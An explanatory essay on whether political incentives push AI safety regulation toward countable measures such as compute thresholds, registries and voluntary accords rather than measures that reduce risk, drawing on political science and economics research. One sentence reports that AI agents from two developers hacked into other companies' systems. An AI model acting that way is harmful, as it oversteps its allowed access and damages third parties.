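# Why AI safety regulation may favour measures that can be counted over measures that reduce risk

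## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI safety regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and voluntary commitments through which governments try to keep AI from causing serious harm. It has grown quickly, particularly in the United States. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), state lawmakers there introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and enacted almost 150. The bills cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI systems.

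Five instruments recur in the rules for the most capable models. A compute threshold places extra duties on developers who train a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025). Registration requires a developer to tell a government office about a model before offering it in the country. China registers algorithms and chatbots, while the United States had no AI-specific registration regime when Hadfield (2026) compared the two in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. A published safety plan is a developer's own account of the dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. An incident report tells the authorities that something has gone wrong. In an outside audit, an independent party examines a company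 and reports whether it meets a stated standard.

The claim is that political incentives push regulation toward measures that can be counted, even when other measures would reduce risk more. A politician can take credit for a threshold, a registry or a signed commitment, but gets little credit for preventing a disaster because nobody sees it happen. If this incentive is strong, a government may end up with rules that are easy to check but give less protection than it could have had for the same effort.

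### Three claims in one

Put that way, the claim runs together statements about three groups of people:

1. Lawmakers choose measures that earn them visible credit over measures that would reduce more risk.
2. Agencies then report their own activity instead of its results.
3. Firms then satisfy the measure instead of reducing the risk behind it.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A legislature might adopt a filing requirement only because experts recommended it, and firms might still respond with boilerplate. A president might hold a ceremony purely for publicity and, in doing so, commit companies to something that works. An agency might enforce a badly chosen rule with real attention to harm. The statement about lawmakers also depends on what political scientists call traceability, which means that voters can trace an effect to a government action and then to a particular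 politician.

The distinction also affects which remedies would work. If lawmakers choose good measures and firms game the rules, better drafting would fix much of the problem, and voters have little to do with it. But if lawmakers themselves prefer showy measures, better drafting will not help much, because the rules they commission will reflect that preference.

### Legible and effective, output and outcome

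A measure is legible if an outsider can easily verify that it has been carried out, usually by counting something or checking a document. For example, a rule that every rented flat must have a smoke alarm is legible because an inspector only has to look at the ceiling.

An effective measure lowers the expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) compared with what would have happened without it. Replacing the old wiring inside the walls is effective, though tenants can't see the difference. Smoke alarms save lives, so they are effective as well as legible. Since a measure can be both, the claim about AI regulation needs evidence that legibility and effectiveness diverge in practice.

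An output is what an agency or firm does, and an outcome is the change in harm that follows. The number of flats that a fire department inspects in a year is an output, and any fall in deaths from fire that follows is an outcome. *39 U.S.C. § 2801* (2019), which applies to the Postal Service, defines an output measure as "the tabulation, calculation, or recording of activity or effort" and an outcome measure as a comparison of a programme's results with its intended purpose. By these definitions, the 1,200 state bills and the 150 enactments are outputs, as are the number of models in a registry and the number of audits that companies complete.

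The complaint that governments prefer to report outputs is much older than AI policy. In *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993*, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (1993) argued for a law on measuring results. It cited a resolution by the American Society for Public Administration, which said that most reports on government operations covered spending and activity counts, and that few gave timely information on effectiveness. The committee also quoted Richard Fogel of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. He said most agencies did not want measures of results because "it is easier not to be held accountable" without them. Agencies would have this motive to protect themselves even if no voter ever read a report.

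A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one they cannot measure directly. An insurer who cannot see the wiring in a block of flats may judge it by the building's age. In AI law, training compute is a proxy for how dangerous a model might be.

### Scott's idea of legibility

The term "legibility" comes from the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) treats states' efforts to settle nomads and other mobile people as part of a broader effort to make society legible. Premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings, harvests or even identities. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers gave officials a clearer view. Scott describes societies as legible to the state. Calling a rule legible extends the word slightly, to mean that an official can easily tell whether somebody has complied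 with it.

Scott describes the procedure in three steps. Officials fix a common unit, such as a size class of tree or a standard plot of land. They sort every case into the units and count. Then they add up the counts, and from the totals they can learn things nobody knew, such as how tuberculosis varies with income. At each step they discard whatever does not fit the unit.

What they discard can matter. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online journal Cato Unbound, Scott gives the example of the French tax on doors and windows, which dates from the 1790s. The number of doors and windows closely matched the size of a house, and an assessor could count them by walking around it. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate, but the harm to rural health lasted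 more than a century. German foresters of the late eighteenth century had gone further. They valued the forest only for its timber yield, and replanted it with a single species in straight rows so that it would be easier to count and cut. Yields were good for nearly a century, but then the soil was exhausted and growth declined steeply. For most of that time, the new forests would have seemed a success by the foresters' own measure.

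Scott writes that simplifications are like "abridged maps" and are by themselves "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft". His stories are therefore not a case against counting, and Dean Ball, who applies his idea critically to AI in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, does not read him as making one. Scott points to the network of sample hospitals that allowed American public health officials to identify toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. He also reproduces a 1941 map on which the statistics office of occupied Amsterdam marked where the city's Jews lived. In both cases, legibility increased what officials could do but did not determine their purposes.

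In Scott's account, a full disaster requires four things at once: administrative simplification, an overconfident faith in the scientific planning of society, an authoritarian state willing to impose the plan by force, and a civil society too weak to resist. AI regulation in a democracy has the simplification and perhaps, at times, some of the overconfidence, so the famines and forced resettlements he describes are a poor guide to what a compute threshold will do. The more modest lesson that still applies is that a proxy leaves things out, and people change their behaviour once consequences depend on it.

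Illegibility also causes harm. Replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong described a late Roman countryside where the emperor's officials knew little of what went on and a great landlord's hired men beat tenants who displeased him. The state's ignorance did not free those tenants. AI companies are very different from Roman landlords, but governments similarly depend on insiders. Most of what governments know about advanced models, Hadfield argues, is what companies have chosen to disclose, and many of the people who could answer the difficult questions have signed confidentiality agreements. Scott calls such insiders "local trackers" and warns that they are likely to bring in their own interests. A government that refused on principle to count anything would have to rely heavily on what the companies told it.

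### What officials can measure and what voters can see

"Visible" and "measurable" are easy to confuse in this debate, but a policy can be one without the other. Administrative legibility is how easily officials can measure and apply a rule. Public visibility is how easily voters and journalists notice a measure.

A FLOP count has high administrative legibility, since an official can compare a developer's figure with the number in the statute. It has almost no public visibility, because few voters could say what a floating-point operation is. Adding up operations is far easier than measuring danger, though *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for deciding which activities belong in the total or how to report it.

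Hadfield's proposal for a national registry is an even clearer case, because the public would never see its contents and politicians seem unlikely to campaign on it. Developers would disclose a model's size, training data, tests and known risks to the government in confidence, since the aim is "legibility to the state", which is separate from public transparency. She and her co-authors suggested an initial threshold just beyond the largest model then available, where the state's knowledge of models ends, without claiming that danger begins there.

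President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The midterm elections were five weeks away, and a poll that month had found 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The one-page accord was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It promised "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). On the day it was signed, an official would have had little basis for judging whether a given company was complying.

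Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Political scientists call this credit claiming, a politician's effort to be seen as personally responsible for something voters like. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start". He may be right, and outside auditors with real access could make the accord effective. The ceremony is evidence of what politicians find rewarding, but it provides very little evidence of how much risk the pact will remove.

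The driveway is meant to win credit from an audience, whereas the FLOP count suits officials, who want rules that they can apply to every company alike, defend in court and administer with the staff they have. Scott quotes the historian Theodore Porter on the "strong incentive to prefer precise and standardizable measures to highly accurate ones", which arises because an accurate method is of little use to an organisation if another office cannot repeat it. That incentive would exist even in a country without elections, so a compute threshold is weak evidence that lawmakers are chasing votes, even if it turns out to be a poor proxy for risk.

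### What would show a bias

Establishing a bias toward countable rules requires evidence that lawmakers had a more effective measure available at similar cost and passed it over because they could not have shown its results. A long list of countable rules is not enough, because those rules may have been the best available.

Suppose a legislature can fund either a public registry of models or engineers to test models in a government laboratory, and good evidence favours the engineers. If members chose the registry because they could announce the number of entries, their choice was biased in the sense used here. It was not biased in this sense if they chose the registry because the engineers would have cost five times as much, or because nobody knew how to run the tests. Industry lobbying might also have blocked the laboratory, leaving the public with the same weak rule for a different reason.

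It is hard to tell whether a regulation is "effective" at preventing catastrophic harm. Suppose an excellent regulation cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% without the regulation and 95% with it, so a decade without one is almost no evidence that the regulation works. Even a century without one (37% against 61%) would not settle the question. These figures also assume that the danger stays constant, and the danger from AI has shown no sign of doing so. Comparing countries helps less than it would for building codes, for example, because developers release the same AI models in many countries.

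Smaller failures are more frequent. The Straits Times noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. But a rule that requires companies to report such events will itself increase the number reported, so that number may rise while safety improves.

There is also no accepted standard for adequate AI regulation. Bank regulators can translate "banks should be safe" into a capital ratio that an auditor can check, though the ratio is itself a proxy. AI regulators have nothing comparable, and the best-known indices of AI governance mostly count laws, strategies and institutions, which are outputs rather than outcomes. Even where outcomes can be measured, it takes careful research to attribute a change to a particular regulatory procedure, as the legal scholar Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes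 Around the World* (2014).

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs considered the general form of this problem in 1993. It conceded that measurable goals might be impractical for a few programmes, but it warned managers not to conclude this too quickly, because waste is more likely when nobody can tell whether a programme is succeeding or failing. For AI, this problem means that much of the evidence about how lawmakers, agencies and firms behave has to come from older fields, where floods, pollution and bank failures happen often enough to count.

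## How voters connect a policy to a politician

Lawmakers can win votes with a measure only if voters connect it with them. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), a book about the United States Congress, the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold worked out what that connection requires. In his account, voters reward or punish a legislator for the results of a policy only when:

1. they notice an effect;
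2. they see a government action as the cause of that effect; and
3. they can see what the legislator personally contributed to the action, for instance by voting for it.

Some effects are much easier to notice than others. Arnold's examples of noticeable effects, which Hamel (2025) quotes in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, include losing a job and paying a new tax. If a policy makes bread a few cents cheaper, even people who buy it every day will probably miss the change. Wikisum's *Arnold*, a summary of the book by graduate students, adds that people tend to notice effects that are relatively large, that come soon after the policy or that affect their neighbours. They are also more likely to notice an effect when an "instigator", such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, complains about it loudly and well.

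Whether voters see the government behind an effect depends on what Arnold calls the causal chain, the series of steps between a policy and its results. The American food stamp programme has a short chain because the government itself puts money on a card every month. Private insurers run Medicare's drug plans under their own names, which adds a step and makes the government's role harder to see. Hamel cites research by Suzanne Mettler, who found that people who get indirect benefits like these are much less likely to believe that they receive government benefits.

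Voters often find it hardest to see what their own legislator did. They cannot credit one party if the leaders of both backed the policy, and many do not know who represents them. A political scientist told the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, that only 22% of Tennessee voters in one survey could pick their state legislator's name from a list, 16 percentage points fewer than could pick their member of the US House of Representatives. State legislators introduced those 1,200 AI bills in 2025, so much of American AI law comes from legislators whose names most of their voters may not recognise.

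Arnold assumes that legislators make these calculations too. According to Wikisum, members first ask which option would help their re-election more, and consider other factors if they see no difference. They also allow for people who aren't paying attention now but might form a strong opinion if an instigator roused them.

Coalition leaders, the legislators or activists who assemble a majority for a bill, can lengthen or shorten the chain connecting a policy to a politician. They lengthen it when a measure has unpopular costs. They might attach a pay rise for members to an unrelated bill, or combine many measures in one omnibus bill so that no recorded vote shows who supported each one. They shorten it to win credit, for example by holding a separate recorded vote or having the government provide a benefit directly. They can also argue for the bill on its merits, often by appealing to national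 defence, or offer concessions to gain more supporters.

Arnold wanted to explain how Congress passes laws with widespread benefits and concentrated costs, since its members' incentives favour the reverse. AI safety laws usually have this form, because everybody becomes a little safer while a few companies pay. His theory therefore does not imply that legislators will always neglect such laws, though it does suggest that the laws need a skilled leader.

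### A register of models and the security of model weights

Suppose a legislature is considering two measures. One would require developers to list every advanced model in a public online register (unlike Hadfield's registry, which would be confidential). The other would require them to protect their models' weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

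The register does well on two of Arnold's conditions. The government's role is plain because the government runs the website, and the legislator's role is on record in the list of sponsors and the vote. The register is weaker on effect, because it is an output, and nobody feels a smaller chance of disaster when a model is added to it. Voters can complete the chain only if they accept the register itself as the result.

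Better security fails on all three. When a thief gives up, voters have nothing to notice, and the company may prefer not to mention the attempt. If it did come out, the credit would go to the company's engineers, who did the work. The legislator who voted for the security standard would be even further removed from the result than the agency that wrote its details.

A successful theft of model weights would change this at once. Voters would hear about it, and an instigator could ask which members had opposed stricter rules. Legislators who think as Arnold supposes would anticipate this, so they have some electoral reason to care about security even while the public ignores it. A coalition leader could also shorten the causal chain between policy and visible result before any theft occurs. Foreign spies are an obvious threat to model weights, so the leader could easily appeal to national defence,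 and a government team could try to break into the companies and announce how many attempts failed. Legislators would then have a result to show, though the number would be a proxy for security and companies might learn to prepare for the test.

### Credit for a position

David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) describes how members of Congress seek re-election by advertising their names, claiming credit and taking positions. Credit claiming works only if voters believe the member made something good happen. Position taking requires less of voters, because a member can win their approval by saying the right thing or sponsoring the right bill. A politician who proposes an AI register can therefore win approval before the register exists, and even if it never does, since voters judge the stance and need not notice any effect.

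*Worth a Try?* (2025), a study of bills with no chance of becoming law, found that voters strongly rewarded sponsors who shared their party and their view of the issue. The effect was stronger among the voters most likely to hear about such bills, and data on legislators' real behaviour showed the same pattern. Some of the AI bills of 2025 may have been introduced to win this kind of support. Only about one in eight AI bills became law that year, but most bills on most subjects fail, so that figure alone is weak evidence of sponsors' motives.

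Claiming credit for actual achievements seems to help legislators less than Mayhew's account would suggest. Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, examined the newsletters and social media posts of members of Congress from 2009 to 2022. The members who claimed the most credit were the most effective lawmakers. When the researchers showed such messages to survey respondents, more of them believed the claims than not, and they thought better of the legislator. Yet members who claimed more credit had no higher approval among their own constituents, and the data were extensive enough to rule out even a small advantage. The likely reason is that very few constituents read the messages, since probably only 1% to 5% subscribe to a member's newsletter or follow the member online.

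Even building projects earn few votes. Hamel and Lanie Richards studied earmarks, the spending items that members secure for their districts (in Lewis's 2025 research digest, *Institutional Lockdown*). Earmarks were associated with modestly higher vote shares for incumbents in geographically smaller districts, but not in larger ones. No voter lives near a register of AI models, so any direct reward for it is probably even smaller.

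Simas and colleagues suggest that legislators may be addressing journalists, organised interests and fellow politicians, who read these messages and can check them. For AI, such an audience might weaken the bias toward showy measures, since specialists can tell whether a security rule is useful. But some of those specialists work for the companies the rule would apply to.

### Fear of blame

Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. If he is right, politicians will probably do more to prevent the disasters they expect voters to blame them for.

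*A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) examined how people blame the government for failing to prevent terrorism. Of 60 students, 55% said the Department of Homeland Security should weigh both the likelihood of an attack and its consequences, and almost none wanted it to concentrate on the attacks for which the public would blame it most. But when asked about specific attacks, another 111 students said they would blame the government more for failing to stop a hijacked airliner than a truck bomb, even though they thought terrorists were more likely to use a truck bomb and the study described the two attacks as equally deadly.

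Experts' budget priorities were also more closely related to blame than to likelihood. The researchers surveyed members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom weigh outcomes by their probabilities for a living, and 293 completed the survey. Some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 possible attacks, and the others rated how likely each attack was. Everyone then said how much budget priority each attack deserved. On average, an individual's budget priorities correlated at 0.63 with blame and 0.23 with likelihood.

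Blame may not have produced those priorities. In a further study of 115 adults, severe attacks attracted both more blame and higher budget priority, and the link between blame and budgets was no longer statistically significant after controlling for severity. In the last experiment, respondents who saw a ranking of the attacks by likelihood gave more priority to the likelier ones, but the ranking had no effect on whom they would blame. A minister who budgets by probability could therefore have the public's agreement before an attack and still be blamed after it. The groups were small, with about 18 people making each kind of judgement. The experiments show what blame politicians can expect, but not how they respond to it, because none of the respondents had to face voters.

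Fear of blame could also lead politicians to favour measures that reduce risk over registers. An AI catastrophe would be severe and upsetting, so any politician who expected to be in office at the time would have a strong reason to prevent it, but few would expect to be. The regulation in the earlier example, which cuts the annual chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, lowers the chance over a four-year term from about 3.9% to 2.0%. The politician would lose political support over the regulation in every term, but it would prevent a catastrophe in only about one term in fifty.

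A register costs less, and its sponsor could point to it at the inquiry, but that defence might not work. McGraw and colleagues tested only one way to reduce blame, telling people how likely each attack was, and it failed.

### Government jobs and school fees

The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, is a good test of whether traceability matters. Two of its large employment programmes, the Works Progress Administration (WPA) and the Public Works Administration (PWA), built roads, schools and hospitals, and Roosevelt's Democrats championed both. The WPA hired workers itself and paid them with government cheques. The PWA paid private construction firms, which did their own hiring. Only 35% of the PWA's money went on wages at the building sites, and much of the rest bought materials. The PWA acknowledged that workers in the factories that made those materials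 "had no way of knowing" where their wages came from.

Hamel compared county results in presidential elections from 1916 to 1944 to see whether places that received more money from the Works Progress Administration (WPA) or the Public Works Administration (PWA) moved further toward the Democrats than others in the same state. Cities and areas of high unemployment were becoming more Democratic anyway, so he compared counties with similar populations. Raising WPA spending from the 10th percentile ($10 a person) to the 90th ($89) increased the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.46 percentage points. PWA spending seemed to help the Democrats at first, but adjusting for population cut the estimate by about 90% and left no detectable effect.

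The WPA was also bigger than the PWA and took nearly all its workers from the relief rolls, while the PWA's contractors employed more skilled labour. Hamel therefore looked separately at school construction in California, where the two workforces were more alike. The estimates were in the same direction as his main result, but 58 counties were too few to establish that one programme had a larger effect than the other. He also cites a study that found the opposite of what Arnold's theory predicts. Governors who introduced a state earned income tax credit gained approval and votes, even though most recipients of such credits do not think of them as government help.

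People notice new jobs, so this comparison tests only whether they recognise the government as the source of a benefit they have already noticed. Voters would not notice better security for model weights in the first place. The history of the PWA is also evidence against the claim about lawmakers. The PWA received about a third of the $12 billion that the two programmes spent and built most of the new schools of the period, but Hamel found no evidence that it won votes. Politicians funded it despite its poor traceability, though they may have expected credit that never came.

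Schooling in Africa is a closer parallel to AI regulation, because voters can check one kind of promise about it but not another. They can see whether a president who promised to abolish primary school fees has done so. If the president promised better schools and the roof still leaks, parents cannot tell whether the president sent too little money or a local official wasted it. Harding and Stasavage (2012), in *What Democracy Does (and Doesn't do) for Basic Services*, therefore expected competitive elections to make schooling free but do little to improve it.

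In household surveys from 29 countries, people who had been of school age under a leader chosen in a multiparty election were about 4 percentage points more likely to have attended primary school, a result just short of statistical significance. Free schooling was associated with a 5-point increase. In an analysis that included both, most of the effect of free schooling remained, while the effect of democracy shrank and was not significant. Democracies seem to have raised attendance mainly by abolishing fees, and governments were especially likely to abolish them soon after a contested presidential election. There was no sign that democracies employed more teachers, and they had more pupils per teacher than other countries.

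Harding and Stasavage also looked at voters in Kenya, where President Kibaki's government decided to abolish school fees in 2002. In a survey three years later, people who favoured free schooling were more likely to say they would vote for Kibaki. Reports of overcrowded classes, missing materials and poor classrooms had no significant relation to how people said they would vote. The first result is weak, because people who already liked Kibaki might have endorsed whatever he did. But the same loyalty should have led them to describe their schools more favourably, so the lack of a significant link with school quality is more convincing.

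This is good evidence that elections can favour promises that voters are able to check. If a politician promises an AI register by a certain date, voters can see whether it appears, but nobody outside the companies could easily check a promise to make model weights harder to steal. Abolishing school fees was easy to check and also got more children into school. A register would be comparable only if it reduced risk. Harding and Stasavage also limit their argument to states with weak capacity, where a president's orders may never reach the village school. Richer governments are better at carrying out their decisions, but their voters can see no more of what happens inside an AI company than Kenyan parents could see of what happened inside the education ministry.

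### What legislators believe about voters

Mildenberger and Sahn (2025), in *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, tested whether legislators think as Arnold supposed, using two survey experiments on legislators and the public. They examined how support for a policy depends on its features, including whether voters could trace its effects to legislators' actions, and whether it also matters if the problem itself can be traced to politicians. Legislators responded to both kinds of traceability, while prospective voters responded to neither. The two groups had similar preferences about the policies' other features.

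Politicians may therefore be acting on a mistaken belief about voters. If so, they could keep favouring measures they can take credit for even if voters don't reward them for it. The usual explanation for this bias would then need correcting, because the public would not be asking for registers and ceremonies. The remedy would also be different, since good evidence about what voters respond to might change the behaviour of legislators who are mistaken but would only encourage those who are right.

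The experiments do not establish that legislators are mistaken, though. Respondents were judging policies in a survey, whereas Arnold's theory is mainly about what voters do after they have felt a policy's effects. WPA workers could vote for the party that gave them a job without having an opinion about traceability. A legislator who prefers traceable policies may be thinking ahead to the next election, and Hamel's results suggest that this legislator would be right about jobs. This defence is weaker for AI safety, because voters may never feel the effect of a measure that works by preventing something. A legislator who expects their gratitude for such a measure is probably relying on experience with other kinds of policy.

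Voters' preferences in a survey also may not carry over into votes in a legislature. Matsusaka (2025) studied roll-call votes and found little sign that the prospect of re-election affected them. Legislators were no more likely to vote with the majority of their district if the seat was competitive, if they had no term limits or if media attention was high. Matsusaka concludes that elections mostly select candidates who share their voters' ideology and then vote according to it. The finding concerns which side legislators take, and is weaker evidence about how they design a law. A member could support AI safety out of conviction and still choose a register because colleagues and reporters will see it. Even so, if electoral credit strongly influenced lawmakers, those most at risk of losing their seats would probably vote differently from the rest.

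## Why governments overspend on visible precautions

In an election, voters make a single decision about everything a government has done, including work they cannot observe. Economists have a general theory of what happens to unobserved work, and others have applied it to terrorism and famine. The best evidence on whether the theory holds comes from floods, hurricanes and old water pipes.

### Rewarding one task among several

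Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A principal relies on an agent, such as an employee, to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The agent's time is limited, so time spent on one task leaves less for the others. If the principal pays a bonus for a measurable task, the agent shifts effort toward it and neglects the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, for example, has a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity.

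Even a test that measured arithmetic perfectly would not solve this problem, because a large bonus for arithmetic would still draw time away from everything else. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can work better than a bonus, because many people will willingly do some of the unmeasured work if no bonus pulls them away from it. An employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. The problem is much smaller when the tasks support each other. For example, a child who learns to read for a test can also read for pleasure.

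Suppose an AI agency must keep a complete register of models and also investigate how companies test them. If legislators ask only about the register, the investigations will probably suffer, even if the register is useful. Two separate offices might do better if the legislature kept funding the investigative office despite its lack of countable output.

### Visible and hidden counterterrorism

Voters can make a government's re-election depend on what they see. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models this with voters, a government and a terrorist organisation as the players.

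The government divides its counterterrorism money between observable and hidden measures. Observable measures, such as screening airline passengers, guard against one tactic, and terrorists respond by moving to others. Hidden measures, such as intelligence work, help against all tactics. Politicians can also divert money to their own benefit, which economists call rent-seeking. Voters see the screening, but they cannot distinguish money spent on intelligence from money that politicians have taken.

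A government that wanted only to maximise security would fund observable and unobservable protection until the last dollar spent on each bought the same amount of safety. Voters cannot enforce this balance. If they re-elected any government that claimed to have spent heavily on intelligence, a dishonest one could take the money and make the same claim. Voters can insist only on protection they can check, so electoral pressure produces more observable protection than is best for security.

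If these voters suspect that hidden money is being diverted, they are better off demanding something they can see, even though they would want an honest government to spend more of the money on intelligence. This explanation treats them as neither foolish nor short-sighted, whereas the familiar complaint is that politicians stage "security theatre" for a gullible public. The remedy is also different, because telling people that airport queues do little good will not change what they should demand unless they also have a reason to trust the hidden spending.

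In Bueno de Mesquita's model, overspending on visible precautions is worse when politicians put more weight on rents or care less about terrorism than voters do, and when terrorists have many tactics to choose from. One remedy he suggests is for voters to ask less of the government in other areas. This makes holding office more attractive, so the government has more to lose by acting against voters' interests.

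### A budget of 10

These invented numbers illustrate how distrust changes the best budget. A government has 10 units of money. It spends *v* on visible protection and *h* on hidden protection, which together produce safety of 2√*v* + 4√*h*. Each extra unit spent on either kind adds less safety than the one before, and hidden protection produces twice as much safety as visible protection for the same spending.

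If all the money is spent as intended, the best split is 2 visible and 8 hidden, which gives safety of 14.1. If officials divert three quarters of the hidden money, only a quarter of *h* improves safety, so the second term falls from 4√*h* to 2√*h*. Visible and hidden spending are then equally productive, so the best split is 5 and 5.

| Hidden money diverted | Visible spending | Hidden spending | Safety |
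|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 14.1 |
| None | 5 | 5 | 13.4 |
| Three quarters | 2 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Three quarters | 5 | 5 | 8.9 |

Voters who know about the diversion are therefore right to insist on 5 units of visible spending, even though an honest government would spend only 2. But changing the split recovers less than half a point of the 5.7 points of safety they lost to diversion.

Stopping the diversion would be worth far more. An honest government could produce safety of 8.9 with a budget of 4, so voters would gain from any supervision that ended the diversion and cost less than 6 units. But voters may not be able to see whether the supervisors are doing their job either.

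The best level of visible spending also depends heavily on how much money officials divert. If they took only a quarter of the hidden money, the best level would rise from 2 to just 2.5, so mild distrust does not justify putting half the budget into things that voters can see.

### When the government is honest

Visible work can crowd out hidden work even if nobody steals anything. In Mani and Mukand's model (*Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, 2007), voters never see how the government spends its money. They see only the results, and try to work out from them how competent the government is.

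The government provides two public goods. The result for each is the sum of the government's ability, the effort it puts into that good, and luck:

*result = ability + effort + luck*

When a government is equally competent at providing two goods, but luck affects the results of one more than the other, voters learn less about its competence from the good that depends more on luck. They give that good less weight when judging the government, so a government that wants to look competent puts more effort into the good that depends less on luck.

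Under the ordinary rule for combining uncertain evidence, each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of luck for that good. Suppose voters' uncertainty about the government's ability has a variance of 1, and luck has a variance of 1 for the first good and 4 for the second. One more unit of effort then raises voters' estimate of ability by 0.44 if it goes into the first good and by 0.11 if it goes into the second. How much voters need each good does not affect these figures. Voters in such models expect the extra effort on the first good and allow for it, but a government that stopped making it would look incompetent, so the distortion continues.

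Mani and Mukand call this the visibility effect. A good can have low visibility because people rarely observe the result, or because so many other things affect the result that people cannot isolate the government's part. Literacy, for example, is easy to measure but also depends on parents and teachers.

Mani and Mukand's main example is hunger. A famine kills many people in one place within a short time, and everybody can see that the government has failed. Malnutrition kills more people, but gradually and over a wide area. India has been remarkably successful at preventing famine since independence but has a poor record on chronic hunger. They argue that the two are connected, because elections direct the government's effort toward the disaster that voters would notice. They also cite research suggesting that democracies have lower immunisation coverage than autocracies and spend a larger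 share of their health budgets on cures.

In an extension of the model, the gap between the more visible and less visible goods widens as elections become more likely, then narrows once democracy passes an intermediate level. Provision of the less visible good can also settle at a high or low level depending on what voters expect, so a campaign that raises their expectations could improve it permanently.

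### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Natural disasters allow a test of these ideas because a government can spend money before or after a flood. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared changes in federal disaster spending with changes in the presidential vote within each of 3,141 American counties, using elections from 1988 to 2004.

Raising spending on disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person increased the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and planning for earthquakes, had no detectable effect on vote share.

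Yet preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.1% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and preparedness spending only $670 million over two, so a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15, after allowing for interest and depreciation. The $7 figure is an average, and the next project would probably save less because governments tend to fund the most urgent ones first. It is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. In the three fiscal years before the 2000 election, the federal government still spent $34.50 a person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness.

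Some details of Healy and Malhotra's study fit the visibility effect badly, although the overall result appears to support it strongly. They found that relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, did not, even though a cleared street is easy to see. Large preparedness projects also earned no more votes than small ones, though they should be easier to notice. Voters may simply be grateful for a cheque. The researchers could not tell whether people would also reward preparedness that came as a personal payment, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending took that form. They later acknowledged on the political science site Good Authority that they had no direct evidence of why voters behave this way.

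Airport security is one kind of prevention on which governments probably do not underspend. The United States invested heavily in it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This fits Bueno de Mesquita's model, which predicts heavy spending on precautions that voters can see, as every passenger sees airport security. But it is a single case, and the attacks had drawn public attention to hijacking before the spending began, which may also explain the investment.

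Distrust could explain the disaster results too. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, modelled voters who are fully rational but do not know their politicians' motives. These voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. A levee is also a construction contract, so a politician who is unusually keen on levees may be favouring a friend in the business. If voters think this likely enough, they will take heavy spending on prevention as a sign of corruption.

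### Whether voters want prevention

Election results cannot distinguish voters who do not want preparedness from voters who want it but never hear about it. Surveys can help because researchers control what they tell respondents.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave about 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government does. One group first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, which raised their allocation to preparedness by about $5 million. That increase is modest given the size of the claimed savings, so ignorance of the savings is probably only part of the explanation. People who had lived through a disaster did not favour preparedness more than others did.

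Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. After learning what their state spent on each, respondents on average wanted about six times as much spent on both. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators responded to what they believed voters wanted but remained more willing to spend on relief. They generally thought their constituents cared more about relief. Mildenberger and Sahn's experiments on traceability found a similar mismatch, in which legislators attached importance to something voters ignored.

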